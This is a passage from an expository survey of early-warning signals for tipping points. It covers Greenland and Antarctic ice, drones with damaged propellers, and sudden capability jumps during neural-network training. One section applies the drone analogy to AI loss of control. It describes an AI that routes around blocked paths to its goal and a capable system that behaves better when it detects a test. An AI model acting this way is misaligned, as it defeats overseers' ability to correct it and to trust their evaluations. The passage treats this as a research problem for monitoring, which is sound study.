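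Other processes counteract the ice loss. Kypke, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Chaotic fluctuations in Greenland ice streams limit predictability of ice sheet collapse*, describe how warmer air brings more snow and how the bedrock rises as the ice above it gets lighter. The bedrock rises by only millimetres a year, so the effect takes millennia to matter. Ice also flows in to replace some of what melts.

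Robel, Holly and Ambelorun (2026), in *Illusory early-warning signals of Greenland Ice Sheet destabilization*, reduce the balance between melting and ice flow to one equation. With the signs rearranged, it is

dz/dt = β·exp(λ(T + Γz)) − a·z

Here z is the thickness of ice lost, T is the air temperature at the original height of the surface, and Γ is the warming per metre of height lost. The first term is melting, which grows exponentially with temperature, and the second is the inflow of ice. The two are equal in a steady state. If the surface then drops a little further, the extra melting is λΓz times the extra inflow, so the recovery rate is k = a(1 − λΓz). As the air warms, z grows. When λΓz reaches 1, recovery stops and the steady state disappears, which makes this a fold.

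West Antarctica is vulnerable for a different reason. Most of its ice rests on rock well below sea level, and in many areas that rock slopes downward inland. Near the coast the ice becomes thin enough to float, and the place where it lifts off the rock is called the grounding line. If warm seawater melts the ice there, the line retreats onto deeper rock, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice discharges more into the sea, so the ice behind the line thins and begins to float, and the line retreats again. This process, called marine ice sheet instability, can continue after the ocean stops warming, until the line reaches a stable position such as a ridge.

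One such ridge lies about 30 kilometres behind the grounding line of the Thwaites Glacier, which is retreating at about one kilometre a year, according to *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022). Losing Thwaites could destabilise much of West Antarctica. Modellers disagree about whether this region has already passed its tipping point.

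Researchers disagree more about a faster mechanism, marine ice cliff instability, in which floating ice shelves break up and leave tall cliffs that collapse one after another. Nobody has observed this in Antarctica. *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, cites work with three ice-sheet models that found West Antarctica less vulnerable to this instability than researchers had thought. It also cites a study, then under review, that suggests otherwise. The case for a West Antarctic tipping point doesn't depend on cliff collapse, because the grounding-line feedback is enough.

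### Thresholds and collapse times

The 2022 assessment combined evidence from models, observations and ancient climates. The 2025 chapter widened the range for Greenland and left the West Antarctic range unchanged.

| Ice | Best estimate of threshold, 2022 | Range, 2022 | Range, 2025 | Years to collapse (range), 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | 0.8–3.4°C | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |
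| West Antarctica | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | 1.0–3.0°C | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| East Antarctic basins below sea level | 3.0°C | 2.0–6.0°C | 2.0–6.0°C | 2,000 (500–10,000) |

These estimates have changed considerably. In 2008 the estimate for West Antarctica was 3.5 to 5.5°C. The 2025 chapter treats even 1°C as too high for a safe long-term limit there and suggests 0.5°C as a precaution. For Greenland, the new upper end comes from a study that found near-complete loss at 3.2 to 3.4°C. An earlier model that coupled the ice to the atmosphere showed no threshold for complete collapse.

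A single figure for a whole ice sheet may also be the wrong kind of estimate. Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, modelled Antarctica basin by basin. Some basins lost ice gradually as the planet warmed, while others had a threshold. Crossing the first threshold, potentially at only 1 to 2°C of warming, triggered the long-term collapse of about 40 percent of West Antarctica's marine ice. They conclude that Antarctica is several interacting tipping systems. If they are right, basins could collapse one after another without the whole ice sheet having a single tipping point.

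An ice sheet could cross its tipping point unnoticed because it collapses so slowly. Seven metres of sea level rise over 10,000 years averages 0.7 millimetres a year. Between 2010 and 2022, Greenland lost about 196 cubic kilometres of ice a year, enough to raise sea level by roughly half a millimetre a year. An ice sheet that is shrinking to a smaller stable size can therefore lose ice at a similar rate to one that will vanish, and for a long time an observer can't tell from the rate alone which is happening.

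*Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) distinguishes committed change from change that has already happened. It cites a model in which, at 1.6°C of warming, the Greenland ice sheet has only one stable size, about 15 percent of its present volume. Holding that temperature would commit the world to about 6 metres of sea-level rise, nearly all of which has yet to happen.

### Crossing the threshold and coming back

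Because of the same slowness, a system can cross a threshold temporarily without collapsing, which climate scientists call an overshoot. In the fold equation, dx/dt = m − x², the valley disappears once m is negative, but the ball still needs time to fall. If m stays at a fixed negative value, the ball takes about π/√|m| time units to pass the place where the valley was, or about 3 units at m = −1 and 31 units at m = −0.01. If the driver retreats during this time, the valley and the ridge reappear, and the ball rolls back if it hasn't yet fallen past the new ridge. A smaller overshoot can therefore last longer without a collapse, about twice as long if it is a quarter of the size.

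Greenland's past is consistent with this. The ice sheet lost only part of its mass in the warm period that began about 130,000 years ago, but may have collapsed in an earlier one, about 400,000 years ago. That earlier period may have been slightly warmer, but the 2025 chapter attributes the greater loss mainly to its length.

Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023), in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, tested overshoots in two independent ice-sheet models, whose thresholds for abrupt loss were 1.7°C and 2.3°C. They raised the temperature between the years 2000 and 2100, lowered it over the next century, and then held it constant for 100,000 years. If the final temperature was 1.5°C or less, the ice sheet survived and its long-term contribution to sea level stayed below one metre, even after peaks above 6°C. If the final temperature was above the model's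 threshold, the ice sheet eventually disappeared. The peak hardly affected the final state on this schedule because a century is too short for the ice to respond fully.

They then varied how long the cooling took. These results are for a return to 0.5°C above pre-industrial levels:

| Time taken to cool | Greatest sea-level rise along the way |
|---|---|
| Under 500 years | About 0.5 m |
| 1,000 years | Less than 1.25 m |
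| 10,000 years, after the highest peaks | At least 5 m in one model, 7 m in the other |

In all these runs the ice sheet eventually grew back to near its present size. But a coastal city would have been under water for thousands of years in the meantime, so a change of state can do damage even if it isn't permanent.

Recovery was less certain when the final temperature was higher. In one model, an ice sheet that had melted completely did not regrow if the temperature settled less than about 0.5°C below the threshold. In the other, the ice sheet always returned to the size it would have had without the overshoot. Bochow and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the way rising bedrock offsets melting.

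These are coarse models with simplified atmospheres, and the safe range would shrink if the Arctic warmed faster than assumed. The cooling is a larger assumption, because bringing global warming back below 1°C would require removing carbon dioxide on a scale that the 2025 chapter calls hypothetical.

Even someone who knew the exact threshold, and knew that the planet had permanently crossed it, couldn't say when the ice would collapse. Kypke and colleagues ran one of the same ice-sheet models with different warming rates and starting conditions. For the same final warming, the time of collapse differed by tens or even hundreds of thousands of years. In the region where the collapse begins, two neighbouring ice streams in northern Greenland alternated irregularly between surging and stalling. They propose that this chaotic behaviour caused the delays.

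### The warning from western Greenland

In 2021 Boers and the mathematician Martin Rypdal reported critical slowing down in the basin of the Jakobshavn Glacier in western Greenland. According to Blaustein's *Warning Signs of Tipping Point for Greenland Ice Sheet*, they used about 150 years of melt rates inferred from ice cores to derive a history of the ice sheet's height, and found rising variance and an autocorrelation approaching 1. They concluded that this part of the ice sheet may be close to a tipping point, but said more research was needed to establish this, partly because they had left out other feedbacks. The climate scientist Alexander Robinson called the region the "weak underbelly" of the ice sheet and cautioned that the result might not apply to the rest.

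Robel and colleagues argue that the signals are illusory. They examined a detailed reconstruction of surface mass balance, the difference between the snow the surface gains and the ice it loses. The reconstruction keeps the height of the ice fixed, so the melt-elevation feedback cannot operate. Variance still rose across 63 percent of the ice sheet after 1940. Autocorrelation fell across 57 percent of it, including at the ice-core sites where Boers and Rypdal had found a rise.

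The exponential term in their equation accounts for the variance, because one extra degree changes the melt rate by an amount proportional to the current melt rate. If average melting doubles, the same weather produces swings twice as large, and so four times the variance, even if the ice sheet is no less stable. In their simulations, variance rose significantly in more than 98 percent of runs, even far from the threshold. Autocorrelation rose in only about half the runs, and less often closer to the threshold. Boers regards height as a better measure than melt because height is the state variable. But he and Rypdal derived the heights from the melt record, so growing swings in melt could carry over into the heights.

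Robel and colleagues object to the evidence that western Greenland is losing stability, but they don't rule out that it is. The wider evidence is also limited. Global Tipping Points (2023) counted six studies that looked for warning signals in real data from Earth's frozen regions. Three found them, two had mixed results and one was inconclusive.

The ice sheets come closest to meeting the last of the five conditions for a warning, because known feedbacks give good reason to expect a loss of stability, arguably better reason than for the Atlantic circulation. The other conditions are harder to satisfy. Satellites measure the ice well, but Chandler, Langebroek and colleagues note in *Antarctic Ice Sheet tipping in the last 800,000 years* (2025) that observations of Antarctica's gains and losses cover only about 40 years. The ice is also still adjusting to past warming, so it isn't in a stable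 state that it would return to after a disturbance. Warming also amplifies the noise, so the noise isn't steady.

The worst mismatch is in speed. A simple Greenland model in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) has a melting time scale of 470 years. If the driver changes over 50 years, the ratio of the melting time scale to the driver's is about 9, far above Clarke and colleagues' limit of about 0.1.

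*Predicting tipping points* describes four stable states in simulations of Greenland: the present ice sheet, one with only the north left, one with only the south left, and full collapse. Even a genuine slowing in recovery would not by itself show which of the other three states the ice is heading for.

### Abrupt shifts in climate models

Researchers also look for tipping points by searching the output of comprehensive climate models for sudden changes. In their 2022 assessment, Armstrong McKay and colleagues discuss a survey of CMIP5, a set of models that research groups around the world ran under common scenarios. The survey found more than a dozen abrupt changes, most of them in only a few models. The Amazon forest died back in two models, at 2.5 and 6.2°C of warming. The Atlantic circulation collapsed in two and declined gradually in the others. Convection in the subpolar North Atlantic,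 which carries surface water down into the deep ocean, collapsed in five models at 1.1 to 2.0°C and in a sixth at 3.8°C.

This disagreement is hard to interpret because a shift that occurs in two models could be an error in those two, or the rest could lack the processes that produce it. According to the assessment, many models do leave out relevant processes.

Abruptness is also a poor test for tipping. Surveys of the newer CMIP6 models found abrupt losses of Arctic summer sea ice in some simulations, at anywhere from 1.0 to 4.6°C of warming. The 2025 chapter still classes that ice as not a tipping system, with high confidence, because its loss doesn't sustain itself. Most of these simulations also stop in 2100, when an ice sheet that had passed its threshold would have barely begun to collapse, so a search for sudden change can miss tipping in Greenland.

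For this reason, Armstrong McKay and colleagues don't require a tipping point to produce change faster than its cause. Other researchers do, so their definitions exclude ice sheets.

The word "abrupt" blurs the difference between crossing a threshold and seeing the effects, and an analogy with AI has to keep the two separate. People who wait for a visible jump may notice the crossing only long after it happened, which would matter if human control over AI eroded slowly. With ice, the delay also gives people time to turn back, but only if they act before the evidence is clear.

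How fast a change happens is separate from whether anyone can undo it. Arctic summer sea ice could vanish within decades and return if the planet cooled. Greenland's ice could take 10,000 years to melt, but hysteresis would make the loss very hard to reverse. The 2025 chapter cites a model in which the ice sheet could not easily recover after losing enough southern ice to raise the sea by just 0.4 metres. Full regrowth needed greenhouse gas concentrations below pre-industrial levels and took tens of thousands of years.

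## Drones flown with damaged propellers

Researchers can damage a small drone on purpose, watch what happens and start again, which they can't do with the Atlantic circulation. A group from Delft and Wageningen, including Marten Scheffer, who co-wrote the 2009 review, cut pieces off a drone's propellers and looked for slower recovery in its motor speeds. The preprint, *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025, and the journal version, *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026), followed in July 2026. The study is the clearest evidence that the warning signals found in nature also appear in a machine under active control.

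### How a controller hides damage

A feedback controller measures the state of a machine, compares it with a target (the set point), and adjusts the machine to reduce the difference. The drone was a quadrotor, which has four propellers, and its controller ran this loop 1,000 times a second. When a propeller loses part of its blades, it produces less lift, so the controller spins it faster. The drone stays level and looks to an observer like it is hovering normally. But the controller now has less room to increase the propeller's speed further, and this may become visible only when a gust or a sharp turn requires more lift than the propeller can produce.

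Van Beers and colleagues cite the January 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 as a fatal example. According to the accident report, the causes were a build-up of faults, together with control systems that overcompensated and reacted late.

A simulation shows how well a controller can mask problems. In a follow-up paper, *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the Delft researchers simulated a pole balanced on a moving cart and increased the force that topples it, running 100 simulations at each strength.

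| Toppling force (1 = normal) | Average error in pole angle (radians) | Median autocorrelation of the motor's force | Poles that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0029 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.0024 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.0103 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3.0 | 0.544 | – | 98% |

At twice the normal force, the pole balances about as well as it does at half the normal force, but the autocorrelation has already risen. The error becomes easy to see only at 2.5 times the normal force, one step below the force at which nearly every pole falls.

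Controllers often fail because their corrections arrive late. The preprint illustrates this with a weight on a spring:

x″ + 0.9x′ + 0.8x = u

5u′ = −u − Kx

Here x is the displacement, u is the force from a motor, and K is how strongly the controller pushes back. The second equation makes the force lag behind the command. Together the equations give a cubic, s³ + 1.1s² + 0.98s + (0.16 + 0.2K) = 0, whose solutions determine whether disturbances grow or fade. Disturbances fade if 1.1 × 0.98 exceeds 0.16 + 0.2K, which requires K to be below 4.59. The recovery rate falls from about 0.37 at K = 0.5 to 0.09 at K = 3, and reaches zero at K = 4.59. Above that value, the force lags so much that it makes the oscillations grow.

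This differs from the fold in the climate examples. The spring has no second stable state, and its set point stays in place but becomes unstable. The signals measure recovery, though, which slows in both cases.

### The flights

Van Beers and colleagues flew a drone weighing just under 500 grams, both undamaged and with 10 or 15 percent cut from the blades of one propeller at a time. It hovered, flew in circles, or moved between the corners of an imaginary box, and in some flights a large fan blew wind across its path. They completed 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 without damage, 105 with 10 percent damage and 92 with 15 percent.

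The researchers analysed the rotor speeds, because a controller compensates for damage by changing them. They reduced the record from 1,000 readings a second to 500, subtracted a very short moving average, and calculated the autocorrelation between successive readings in a sliding window of 0.6 seconds. They chose the window so that the autocorrelation for the undamaged drone centred on about 0.5, which left room for it to rise.

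The drone consistently went out of control at about 30 percent damage, and in demanding flights it sometimes did so at 15 percent. Damaged blades vibrate, the drone's accelerometer picks up the vibration, and the controller overcorrects. The rotor speeds then swing violently and the drone shoots upward. At 10 percent damage, the drone followed its path almost as well as an undamaged one, but the autocorrelation had already risen.

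Van Beers and colleagues report the size of this effect as a probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reading from the damaged flights is higher than a randomly chosen reading from the undamaged flights, with ties counting as half. Each reading is the median autocorrelation of one rotor over one flight. A value of 0.5 would mean that the readings carry no information about damage, and 1 would mean that every damaged reading is higher than every undamaged one. The result was 0.59 at 10 percent damage and 0.76 at 15 percent.

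Even at 15 percent damage, the undamaged flight has the higher reading in about a quarter of such pairs, so a single reading is a weak basis for grounding a drone. Suppose the readings follow bell curves of equal width, and an operator sets an alarm that 5 percent of undamaged readings would trigger. The alarm would catch about 26 percent of readings at 15 percent damage and 9 percent at 10 percent damage. These figures are rough because the damaged readings actually vary more than the undamaged ones.

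A practical monitor might do better by comparing each rotor with its own past readings. Three of the four readings from each damaged flight come from healthy rotors, and in the example that van Beers and colleagues plot, most of the rise occurs in the damaged one. The location of the damage also matters. Damage to a rear propeller, which works harder because the battery sits at the back, gave a probability of 0.83 at the 15 percent level. Damage to a front propeller gave 0.54 at the 10 percent level, which was not statistically significant.

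The confidence intervals, 0.54 to 0.63 for 10 percent damage and 0.72 to 0.80 for 15 percent, are probably too narrow because they treat the four rotors of one flight as independent, although they share the same air, manoeuvre and controller. A larger limitation is that the 247 flights include only those completed without a crash, so the study shows that the signal rises with damage but not how often an alarm would precede a loss of control, or by how many seconds.

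### A second controller, and a missed signal

The researchers also flew a similar but lighter drone with different control software, Betaflight. A human pilot hovered it in 120 flights. Autocorrelation again rose with damage, but this drone tolerated much more damage before losing control and could still hover at 55 percent. Betaflight relies less on the accelerometer, so vibration disrupts it less. The critical level of propeller damage therefore depends on the drone and its controller, and an engineer can change it by improving the software alone.

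The threshold also depends on how the drone is flying. In the follow-up paper, van Beers and colleagues measured damage by lost thrust, which they estimated from how much faster the damaged rotor had to spin. They made five hovering flights and five figure-of-eight flights at each damage level. With 14.5 percent of the thrust gone, autocorrelation rose visibly in the figure-of-eight flights but not in hover. At 21.5 percent, the rise was clear even in hover. Three of the five figure-of-eight flights at that level crashed, and the drone flew away in the other two. They argue that easy flying can reveal danger in harder flying. These flights support that only for severe damage, since a routine hover would have missed the moderate damage.

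A changing wind can also raise autocorrelation by itself, and the researchers found it hard to separate this from the effect of 10 percent damage. At 15 percent, the effect of the damage dominated.

The paper lists three other limits of the signal. It doesn't show how close the threshold is, and it doesn't identify the cause. It also needs a reference reading from a healthy drone, because only a change from normal is informative. A drone that left the factory close to instability could lose control before its readings changed noticeably.

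Earlier work at Delft ran into similar problems. Van der Pluijm (2020), in *Early Warning Signals for Loss of Control Prediction of a Damaged Quadcopter*, found warning signals but judged that they needed to be more robust, and could not relate them to the time left before loss of control. Chung (2024), in *Loss-of-Control Detection of a Quadrotor Using Critical Slowing Down Theory*, studied flights that did end in loss of control, after a command to spin or roll very fast. Because autocorrelation also jumped during ordinary manoeuvres, Chung ignored it for a short time after each movement of the control stick and added other signs, such as the lag between commanded and actual rotor speed.

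A system can learn directly from examples of failure when there are plenty of them. In *Loss-of-Control Prediction of a Quadcopter Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Altena, van Beers and de Visser (2023) put small drones through 172 real losses of control, all caused by commanding an excessive spin, and trained networks that predicted the event two seconds ahead. Critical slowing down is attractive because it doesn't require examples of failure, but it is somewhat less precise.

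When a propeller suddenly flies off, there is no wear or slowing recovery beforehand, and according to the follow-up, the method can't anticipate such faults. Engineers have to detect them quickly once they happen. A detector built by Strack van Schijndel, Sun and de Visser estimates how well each rotor is working and identified 26 ejected propellers within 30 to 130 milliseconds, with no misses or false alarms.

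### Why the drone suits the method

The drone comes closer to meeting the five conditions than the Atlantic or the ice sheets do. Its electronics record a relevant variable, rotor speed, 1,000 times a second. The controller continually returns the drone to a known set point. The driver, propeller damage, doesn't change during a flight, so the drone has time to settle at each level of damage. In ordinary use, propellers would also wear slowly compared with the fraction of a second a drone takes to correct itself.

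The condition of steady noise holds less well. Wind and manoeuvres vary the noise, and a damaged blade adds vibration, so some of the rise in autocorrelation might come from different shocks instead of slower recovery. The follow-up's simulations suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because they reduced a rotor's thrust without adding vibration and autocorrelation in hover still rose with the damage.

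There is also good evidence that control fails through loss of stability. Engineers know how delay and overcorrection destabilise a control loop, and they can push a drone past its limit as often as they like. Even under these favourable conditions, a single reading of the signal at 10 percent damage was only slightly better than chance.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

Van Beers and colleagues suggest that their indicators could also work in reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars, though they tested only drones. The method might work almost unchanged when AI software steers a car or a robot, because the machine still has a set point and can become unstable around it.

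For a drone, loss of control means that a small disturbance sets off an instability from which it can't recover in time, although *A novel metric for detecting quadrotor loss-of-control* (2024) points out that the term has no agreed definition for quadrotors. People who worry about losing control of AI usually mean that people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions. Such a system could be very stable, just as a drone could fly steadily to the wrong address with normal rotor speeds. If someone blocked one route to the system's goal, it might promptly find another, much as a well-tuned drone returns to its course after a gust. Fast recovery is a sign of health in the drone, but in this system it would be part of the danger.

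The comparison works better if the controller stands for the people and tools that oversee the AI, and the set point for the intended behaviour. Loss of control would then mean that their corrections come too late or have too little effect. The counterpart of rotor speed would be a measure of corrective effort, such as how often overseers must intervene and how long a fault persists afterwards. Records of AI incidents are a poor substitute, because they mostly count failures that oversight did not stop.

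For the method to work, overseers would have to take such measurements many times in the time a correction takes to work. The AI would have to return to the intended behaviour after small departures, and oversight would have to weaken gradually. The overseers would also need a reference period in which they knew that control was sound. A new model may not be comparable with the old one, just as the two drones in the experiment had different limits. Finally, the AI's behaviour must not depend on the measurement. Drones meet this condition, but a capable AI system might behave better when it detects a test.

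## Sudden learning while a network is trained

A neural network can fail at a task for thousands of training steps and then master it almost at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of networks, explains that if a dangerous ability can appear after a little more training, tests of a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that come before the jump, which they can repeat as often as they like. Scores can also jump from one model size to the next, and a finished model's behaviour can change suddenly after further training, but those are separate cases.

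### A jump in the answers, gradual change inside

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds it examples and computes the loss, which measures how far its answers are from the right ones. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, so training is noisy.

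The standard example of a sudden jump is modular addition, or addition on a clock with, say, 97 hours, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. Truong, Truong and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on 1,881 of them (*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, 2026). It got the training sums right within about 500 steps. Its accuracy on new sums stayed near chance for thousands of steps, then jumped to nearly 100 percent, at step 14,360 on average over ten runs. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

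Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had grokked and found that it treated numbers as angles. If the 97 numbers sit evenly around a circle, adding two angles handles the wrap-around automatically, because 110/97 of a turn ends at the same place as 13/97. They also found that this method forms gradually while test accuracy is still flat. Truong and colleagues tracked something similar with a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the network's main internal patterns follow such circles. The score began at about 0.12, reached 0.25 by step 200, and then climbed steadily to 0.62 when test accuracy jumped. A quantity like this is called a hidden progress measure, because it reveals changes in the network during the plateau in test accuracy.

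Language models make similar jumps. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described how induction heads, circuits that continue repeated patterns, form suddenly. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and copies what followed it. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which tags each word with the word before it. The induction head then searches those tags.

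The timing of such jumps is partly random. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a public family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. They used models of 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), with ten runs per size that differed only in their random starting point. On a simple repetition task, every run succeeded at the two largest sizes, but some runs of smaller models never did. The successful runs jumped at different times, though larger models jumped earlier on average. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump into the model saved just before it, most of the new ability appeared immediately. Because this test needs a copy of the model from after the jump, it can locate the change only once it has happened.

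### A geometric alarm

The most striking claim of advance warning comes from Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. The measure, called the commutator defect, tests whether the order of two training steps matters. Take two batches of examples, A and B. From the current weights, make a step on A and then one on B. Return to the start and make the steps in the opposite order. If the loss surface is locally flat, both routes end at the same weights. If it curves, the first step changes the slope that the second one meets, and the end points differ. The defect is

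D = (distance between the two end points) / (length of step A × length of step B)

D's numerator grows in proportion to the slopes and its denominator in proportion to their square, so D can rise because the surface becomes more curved or because the slopes shrink. Xu's alarm goes off when D exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum.

One of the two tasks was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Of 13 runs, 12 grokked, and 11 of those had a detectable onset, which came between 800 and 112,000 steps before the jump. At the lowest learning rate (the size of each training update), the alarm came 2.6 percent of the way to grokking. The other task was to predict how deeply nested each bracket is in a string of brackets. In the per-run results for that task, an alarm came before the jump in all 15 runs that grokked.

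These leads are less useful than they look, because the alarm gives little indication of when grokking will follow. In the SCAN runs the alarm always came early, between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. Two runs with the same learning rate both set off the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The long leads were mostly the result of late grokking.

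Xu fits a power law to the leads, lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18, and proposes using it to estimate when the jump will follow. But the formula requires the grokking step as input, which is what a forecaster wants to know. It also fails for the slowest run, giving a lead of about 140,000 steps even though the network grokked at step 115,000.

The alarm also doesn't reliably distinguish networks that will grok from those that won't. The reported absence of false positives among the six control runs in the SCAN and bracket experiments means only that none of the controls grokked, not that none set off the alarm. An earlier paper, Xu (2026), *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tested six arithmetic operations, two of which the network never learned to generalise. On those two, the defect still rose 30- to 50-fold, well past the tenfold threshold.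 It rose more than 500-fold on the other four, but the two groups overlapped early in training, so the difference was clear only in hindsight. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

### Measures of internal order

Truong and colleagues looked for order in the network's internal activity instead. Just before its output, their network represents each sum as a list of 128 numbers, or a point in 128 dimensions. They measured how evenly the points spread over the possible directions. If a share p of the total variance lies along each direction, the spectral entropy is

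H = −Σ p log p / log 128

H is 1 if the variance is equal in all 128 directions and 0 if it all lies in one. An even spread over 16 directions gives log 16 / log 128, or about 0.57. In the modular addition runs, H fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time of grokking, equivalent to a fall from 44 equally used directions to 19. In all ten runs, H dropped markedly before the jump, on average 1,020 steps earlier, or about 7 percent of the time to grokking.

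To test whether the drop in entropy affects grokking, the researchers blended each example's internal representation with a little of another's. This kept entropy from falling as usual and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. But in a simpler type of network, entropy fell without grokking. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, the method detected the drop before grokking in only five of ten runs, perhaps because these runs grokked too quickly for its detection window.

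They also use the gap between H and its critical value to forecast when the jump will happen. The headline error of about 4 percent applies to forecasts made just before the jump. For an individual run, the 95 percent interval is about 6,000 steps either way, which is wide given that the average run groks at step 14,360.

Some analyses can't serve as forecasts at all. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) treats the largest slopes in a network as overloaded points that pass some of their load to neighbours, as in a simple model of earthquakes. The exponent D (not Xu's defect) describes how the largest cascade grows with network size. D crossed 1 at grokking, from above in modular addition and from below in another task. The separation between runs that later grokked and those that didn't appeared 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data)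 before the jump. But the crossing is visible only after lining up the runs by the time of the jump, which raises the same objection as testing climate signals only on known collapses. And since D compares networks of different sizes, a single run has no value of D to monitor.

### A forecast with the false alarms counted

Earlier work seldom scored its signals as forecasts, with stated dates, error margins and false-alarm rates. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, set out to do this for induction heads. Howe publicly recorded the predictions, and the results that would count as failure, before running each test.

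The main experiment trained 45 very small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty had the same settings and differed only in their random seed. The other 15 could not develop induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, where induction doesn't help with prediction, and five had only one layer, which is too few. These 15 runs make it possible to count false alarms, because any warning that induction is about to develop would be wrong.

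The alarm was the formation of the previous-token head, the first of the two parts that induction needs. It came 975 steps before induction appeared in the median run, or about 15 percent of the way through training. When the alarm came earlier, induction nearly always appeared earlier too (a rank correlation of 0.977). The best rule based on a fall in the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice, so it detected the jump as it happened.

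Howe used the errors on 15 of the runs to set an interval around each forecast, and checked the intervals on the other 15. They were about 300 steps wide. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the alarm narrowed the timing to about a sixth of that range. Howe then applied the rule to new settings without changing it.

| Setting | Forecasts that contained the event | False alarms in blocked runs |
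|---|---|---|
| Original settings, held-out runs | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, rarer repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Howe next tried to make the rule fail, using another language in which knowing the previous word was useful in itself. The previous-token head therefore formed whether or not induction could follow, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was blocked. Understanding why the alarm had failed let Howe fix it by also requiring the first slight improvement in copying. The stricter alarm gave no false alarms in either language, and its median lead was 1,900 steps.

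Predicting the jump in ability a fixed 975 steps after the alarm also failed when the pace of training changed. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the jump. Across 80 runs, the alarm came fairly consistently at about 84 percent of the time to the jump. A new rule, which placed the jump at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, was right in all five runs at a learning rate that had not been used to derive it. The new rule is more robust but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,000, it gives a window of 1,250 steps, compared with 300 under the original rule.

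The method did worse on grokking, where Howe analysed 466 runs. On some arithmetic tasks, no alarm kept false positives below 5 percent, because networks that had formed the right internal structure but could not use it looked further along than networks that were about to succeed. A spectral measure with an apparent lead of 34,200 steps failed its confirmation test, and was found to have mostly detected the experimenter's own intervention. This measure differs from the spectral entropy used by Truong and colleagues, but its failure shows that a long lead in a first experiment can be misleading.

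The tests on real language models are more limited. Howe examined saved versions of models from Pythia and from two generations of OLMo, another public family. The previous-token head appeared before induction in all seven series of models. In Pythia, the head was already clear after about 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), when the models could barely copy. By the next saved version, at about 2.1 billion tokens, they copied well. The largest model had about a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have, and the gaps between saved versions made the lead times imprecise.

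Howe argues that public models can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because each configuration has only one run. But Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models that have ten runs per size, differing only in their random start, so someone could attempt such a test on models up to 410 million parameters.

### Slowing down or signs of a mechanism

None of these signals measures how quickly the network recovers from a disturbance, so none of them shows critical slowing down. The previous-token head is a component of the later ability, so its appearance is more a step in building that ability than a sign that an existing state is becoming unstable. Spectral entropy tracks the formation of a new internal pattern.

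Xu's defect may even indicate the opposite of slowing down. In a valley of the loss surface, training brings a displaced weight back at a rate proportional to the valley's curvature. Slowing down would therefore mean the surface is getting flatter, but Xu interprets the rising defect as growing curvature.

Truong and colleagues suggest a link to critical slowing down, but their own formula is evidence against it. In their fit, the remaining time is proportional to the entropy gap raised to the power 1.65. When half the gap has closed, about a third of the time remains (0.5^1.65 ≈ 0.32). The second half of the gap closes in about half the time the first half took, so entropy approaches its critical value faster and faster.

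A researcher could test this directly by copying a network at many points in training, nudging the weights of each copy, and timing its recovery. Xu pushed the weights in one experiment, but recorded when the network grokked, not how quickly it recovered. The pushes made no difference to the timing in modular arithmetic, but similar pushes in the later experiments on brackets roughly halved the time to grokking.

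### Does a first-order transition give no warning?

Physicks call a transition first-order if a property jumps, as density does when water freezes, and second-order if it changes continuously. *Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) argues that feedback produces first-order transitions in many intelligent systems, and that these transitions give no slowing-down signal. If this is right, the climate method would fail for a large class of sudden changes in AI.

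Their main example is a language model trained repeatedly on its own output, which can lose its variety. If P(s) is the share of option s among N options, the next round's share is

(1 − β)·P(s)^α / Σ P^α + β/N

Here α is how strongly common options reinforce themselves, and β is the fraction of fresh variety added each round. An even spread over all options is stable while α is below 1/(1 − β). Above that threshold, diversity collapses abruptly, and lowering α slightly doesn't restore it.

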